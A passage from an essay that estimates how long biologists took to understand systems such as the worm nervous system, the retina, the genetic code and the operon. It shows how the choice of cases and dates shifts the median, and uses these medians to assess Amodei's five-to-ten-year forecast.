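| All five | 13, 20, 29+, 40+, 53 | 29 to 53 |
| Without the worm | 13, 20, 29+, 53 | 24.5 to 36.5 |
| With the human genome sequence added | 13, 13, 20, 29+, 40+, 53 | 24.5 to 36.5 |
| Finished cases only | 13, 20, 53 | 20 |
| Retina counted until its main algorithm | 2, 13, 20, 29+, 40+ | 20 |
| The same, with later starts for the code and the operon | 2, 2, 5, 29+, 40+ | 5 |

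Dropping the worm or adding the genome sequence changes the median by several years or more, though the genome sequence is a map and arguably doesn't belong on a list of explanations. The choice of dates matters even more. With the same cases, the median falls to five years if the retina is timed until 1965, the genetic code from 1961 and the operon from the mating experiment.

Even the date of a seemingly clear event can be disputed. In the comments on *Whole Brain Emulation*, one reader compared the worm project to landing a rocket upright, which the reader said had been plausible since the 1960s but was first done by SpaceX in 2015. Another replied that the experimental DC-X rocket had done it in 1993. Which date is right depends on whether the rocket must have carried a payload into space first, and "understanding" a nervous system is much harder to define than a landing.

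The cases are also on the list because they are famous, and people forget most projects that fail quietly. For example, jefftk found two projects from the late 1990s that planned detailed simulations of the worm and apparently never completed them. A fairer sample would cover every problem of a certain kind that biologists took on in a given decade, including the ones they abandoned.

These medians come from biology, where experiments are much slower than experiments on neural networks. If experiments took 50 to 80 per cent of the biologists' time, the speed-up formula reduces medians of 5–53 years to about 1–26 years. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years falls well inside that range, but so would a forecast of two years or 25.
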